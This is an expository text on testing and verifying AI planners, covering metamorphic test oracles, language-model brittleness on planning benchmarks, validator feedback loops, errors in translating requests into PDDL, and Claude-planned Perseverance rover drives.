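A policy that fails a test may not be at fault. If a rover starts with an almost empty battery at the bottom of a slope, every policy fails. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by testing the policy on a task and on a relaxed (easier) version of it. If the policy succeeds on the harder task and fails on the easier one, the failure was avoidable and the policy has a bug.

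A tester could give the rover more charge and leave everything else the same. The battery policy above succeeds with 4 units and fails with 5, although a rover with 5 units could do everything that one with 4 can. A tester can tell this is a bug without running a planner. Eniser and colleagues found avoidable failures in three simple games, using relaxations they designed by hand to make obstacles easier to avoid.

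*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* removes the manual work for classical planning. A program uses the domain model to derive which states are at least as easy to solve as others, and records the lowest-cost solution found for each state during testing. If the policy solved state *s* at a cost of 8, and state *t* is at least as easy, the optimal cost from *t* is at most 8. If the policy's solution from *t* costs 12, the policy has a bug. On one type of neural policy, these oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for a better plan.

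Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to four learned planners that follow instructions such as "navigate to a basketball" in a simulated house. One of their relations is that changing the lighting or the furniture's material should never lead to a shorter plan, since the best route is the same. Another is that "pick up the pillow" should not take fewer steps than "find the pillow". On average, 31.9% of their tests exposed a plan that was longer than necessary, ranging from 18.7% to 67.2% depending on the planner and task difficulty. Their program selected tests that were likely to expose different kinds of faults, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use.

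### Wording and length

Language models are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. The best-known demonstration comes from PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues published in 2023. Its main task is the blocks world. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, gives the actions and propositions misleading names, so that picking up a block might become "attack". The logic is identical, so the renaming affects a classical planner only where names influence how it breaks ties. GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 ordinary tasks but fewer than one in twenty of the renamed ones.

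A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger tasks, which had the usual names and needed plans of at least 20 steps.

The two declines have different causes. Renaming does not change the plan's length, so the fall from 98% to 53% measures how much the model relied on familiar words. The larger tasks use familiar words, so the fall to 24% comes from their size. Any system that makes occasional errors can be expected to do worse on longer plans. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step plan is valid 82% of the time and a 100-step plan 37% of the time. o1-preview did much worse than that on the larger tasks, so its error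 rate per step must have risen with the size of the task.

The same study included 100 tasks with no solution. In 54 cases, the model returned a full plan anyway.

Newer models have narrowed both gaps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 domain models and tasks written in PDDL, based on domains from a recent planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Replacing the names in the PDDL with meaningless ones made all three language models solve fewer tasks, but the losses were smaller than earlier studies had found with older models. Stronger models released since then would probably do better still.

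Even with equal scores, a language model gives less assurance than LAMA because its failures are harder to detect. LAMA normally fails by running out of time or memory and returning no plan, whereas a language model often returns a flawed plan that looks like any other, leaving the user to find the mistake.

### Putting the checks back

The most direct remedy is to put a plan validator in a loop with the language model. If the plan warms the camera before the drive, for example, the validator reports that *camera-warm* is false at step 3. A program adds this report to the prompt, and the language model writes another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

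In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback from the validator VAL. It solved 41 of 50 blocks-world tasks, but only 5 of 50 when the names were misleading. This feedback loop is as sound as its validator. It isn't complete, because the model may never produce a valid plan even when one exists, and its failure doesn't prove that none exists. If attempts were independent and each had a 30% chance of success, ten in a row would fail only 3% of the time. But a language model tends to repeat its mistakes on a task, so the real failure rate is likely to be higher.

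Replacing the validator with a second call to the language model removes the guarantee. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found in 2024 that GPT-4's results got much worse when it criticised its own answers, and much better when a sound external program checked them.

A second design leaves the planning to a classical planner. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a language model turns an English description of the task into a formal initial state and goals. A person supplies the domain model, a classical planner solves the task, and the language model translates the plan back into English. The planner's guarantees of soundness and completeness hold again, but only for the formal task it received.

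Language models can also write part of the planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked language models for Python functions that estimate how far a state in a given domain is from the goal. They tried several candidates on training tasks, kept the best one and used it to guide an ordinary search. The resulting planner solved more new tasks than the same search with standard heuristics. Any plan it returns is valid even if the estimates are bad, though the planner may be slow or crash.

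The riskier option is to let a language model write the whole planner or the domain model, as the agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games did. Code that works on the training tasks may fail on others. A validator can check each plan a generated planner produces, but it needs a domain model that there is reason to trust.

### From words to a formal task

None of these designs checks whether the formal task is the one the user meant. Suppose an operator asks for a picture of the rock "before the dust storm", and the language model writes the goal *image-sent* without a deadline. The planner finds a plan that delivers the picture after the storm, the validator accepts it, and a certificate could even prove it optimal.

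Zuo, Velez and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Planetarium*. They gave language models English descriptions of planning tasks and compared the resulting PDDL with a correct version. They counted two files as equivalent if they described the same task, even if they described it differently. For GPT-4o, 96.1% of the files were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a task with a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. So for nearly three-quarters of the solvable files, a planner would have solved the wrong task without any warning. Newer models probably make fewer such errors. But the comparison required a correct version of each task, which a user writing a new request doesn't have.

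Engineers can reduce the risk with methods they already use for domain models written by people. They can try plans that should fail, or have a program turn the formal goals back into plain English for the operator to confirm, much as experts reviewed the Remote Agent's requirements in English. A reviewer can still miss a condition that the translation left out, and reviewing every request uses up much of the time the language model saved.

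### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that a language model had planned. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the demonstration, which used Anthropic's Claude models. Route planning is a separate job from the onboard scheduler's, and human planners normally do it by studying the terrain and choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Claude analysed high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

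Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

NASA JPL writes that the route was created without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. According to Anthropic, images taken from the ground, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples more clearly on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. A simulation could have revealed the need for this change only if its terrain data included the ripples.

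The demonstration used a generate-and-check design with several layers. Claude proposed a route and revised it, a simulator tested the commands, engineers reviewed them, and the rover's navigation system could steer around obstacles between waypoints. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this approach to halve the time they spend on route planning, which is a good reason to use it. But two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. Even if they were a random sample of all the drives the rover might make, the failure rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. That limit would apply to Claude and the checks together, and Claude's unchecked routes could fail more often.

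### Will stronger models solve the problem?

Brittleness in language models may well be temporary. Within about two years, the best models went from solving a third of PlanBench's ordinary tasks to solving nearly all of them. Giving the actions and objects in a task misleading names once made almost every plan fail, but it lowers newer models' scores far less. A language model can also call a classical planner or write code instead of working out every step in text.

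A high average score is a poor basis for assurance. A score of 97.8% on 600 tasks means 13 failures. Even with a perfect score, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5%, and that bound applies only to tasks drawn from the same source. A spacecraft with a stuck switch and a failing battery is unlikely to resemble a benchmark task. Benchmark tasks may also have appeared in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. And users have to start testing again with every new version of a model.

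Language models will probably produce good plans as often as optimists expect, and a planner that usually succeeds at the first attempt is faster and cheaper to use. Better models will do less to prevent invalid plans from being carried out, because a validator already stops those plans, whichever model produced them. Progress matters most in translating requests into planning tasks, because no validator can stop translation errors. If a language model misreads one request in a thousand and operators send ten requests a day, the machine will carry out a valid plan for the wrong task about once every hundred days.
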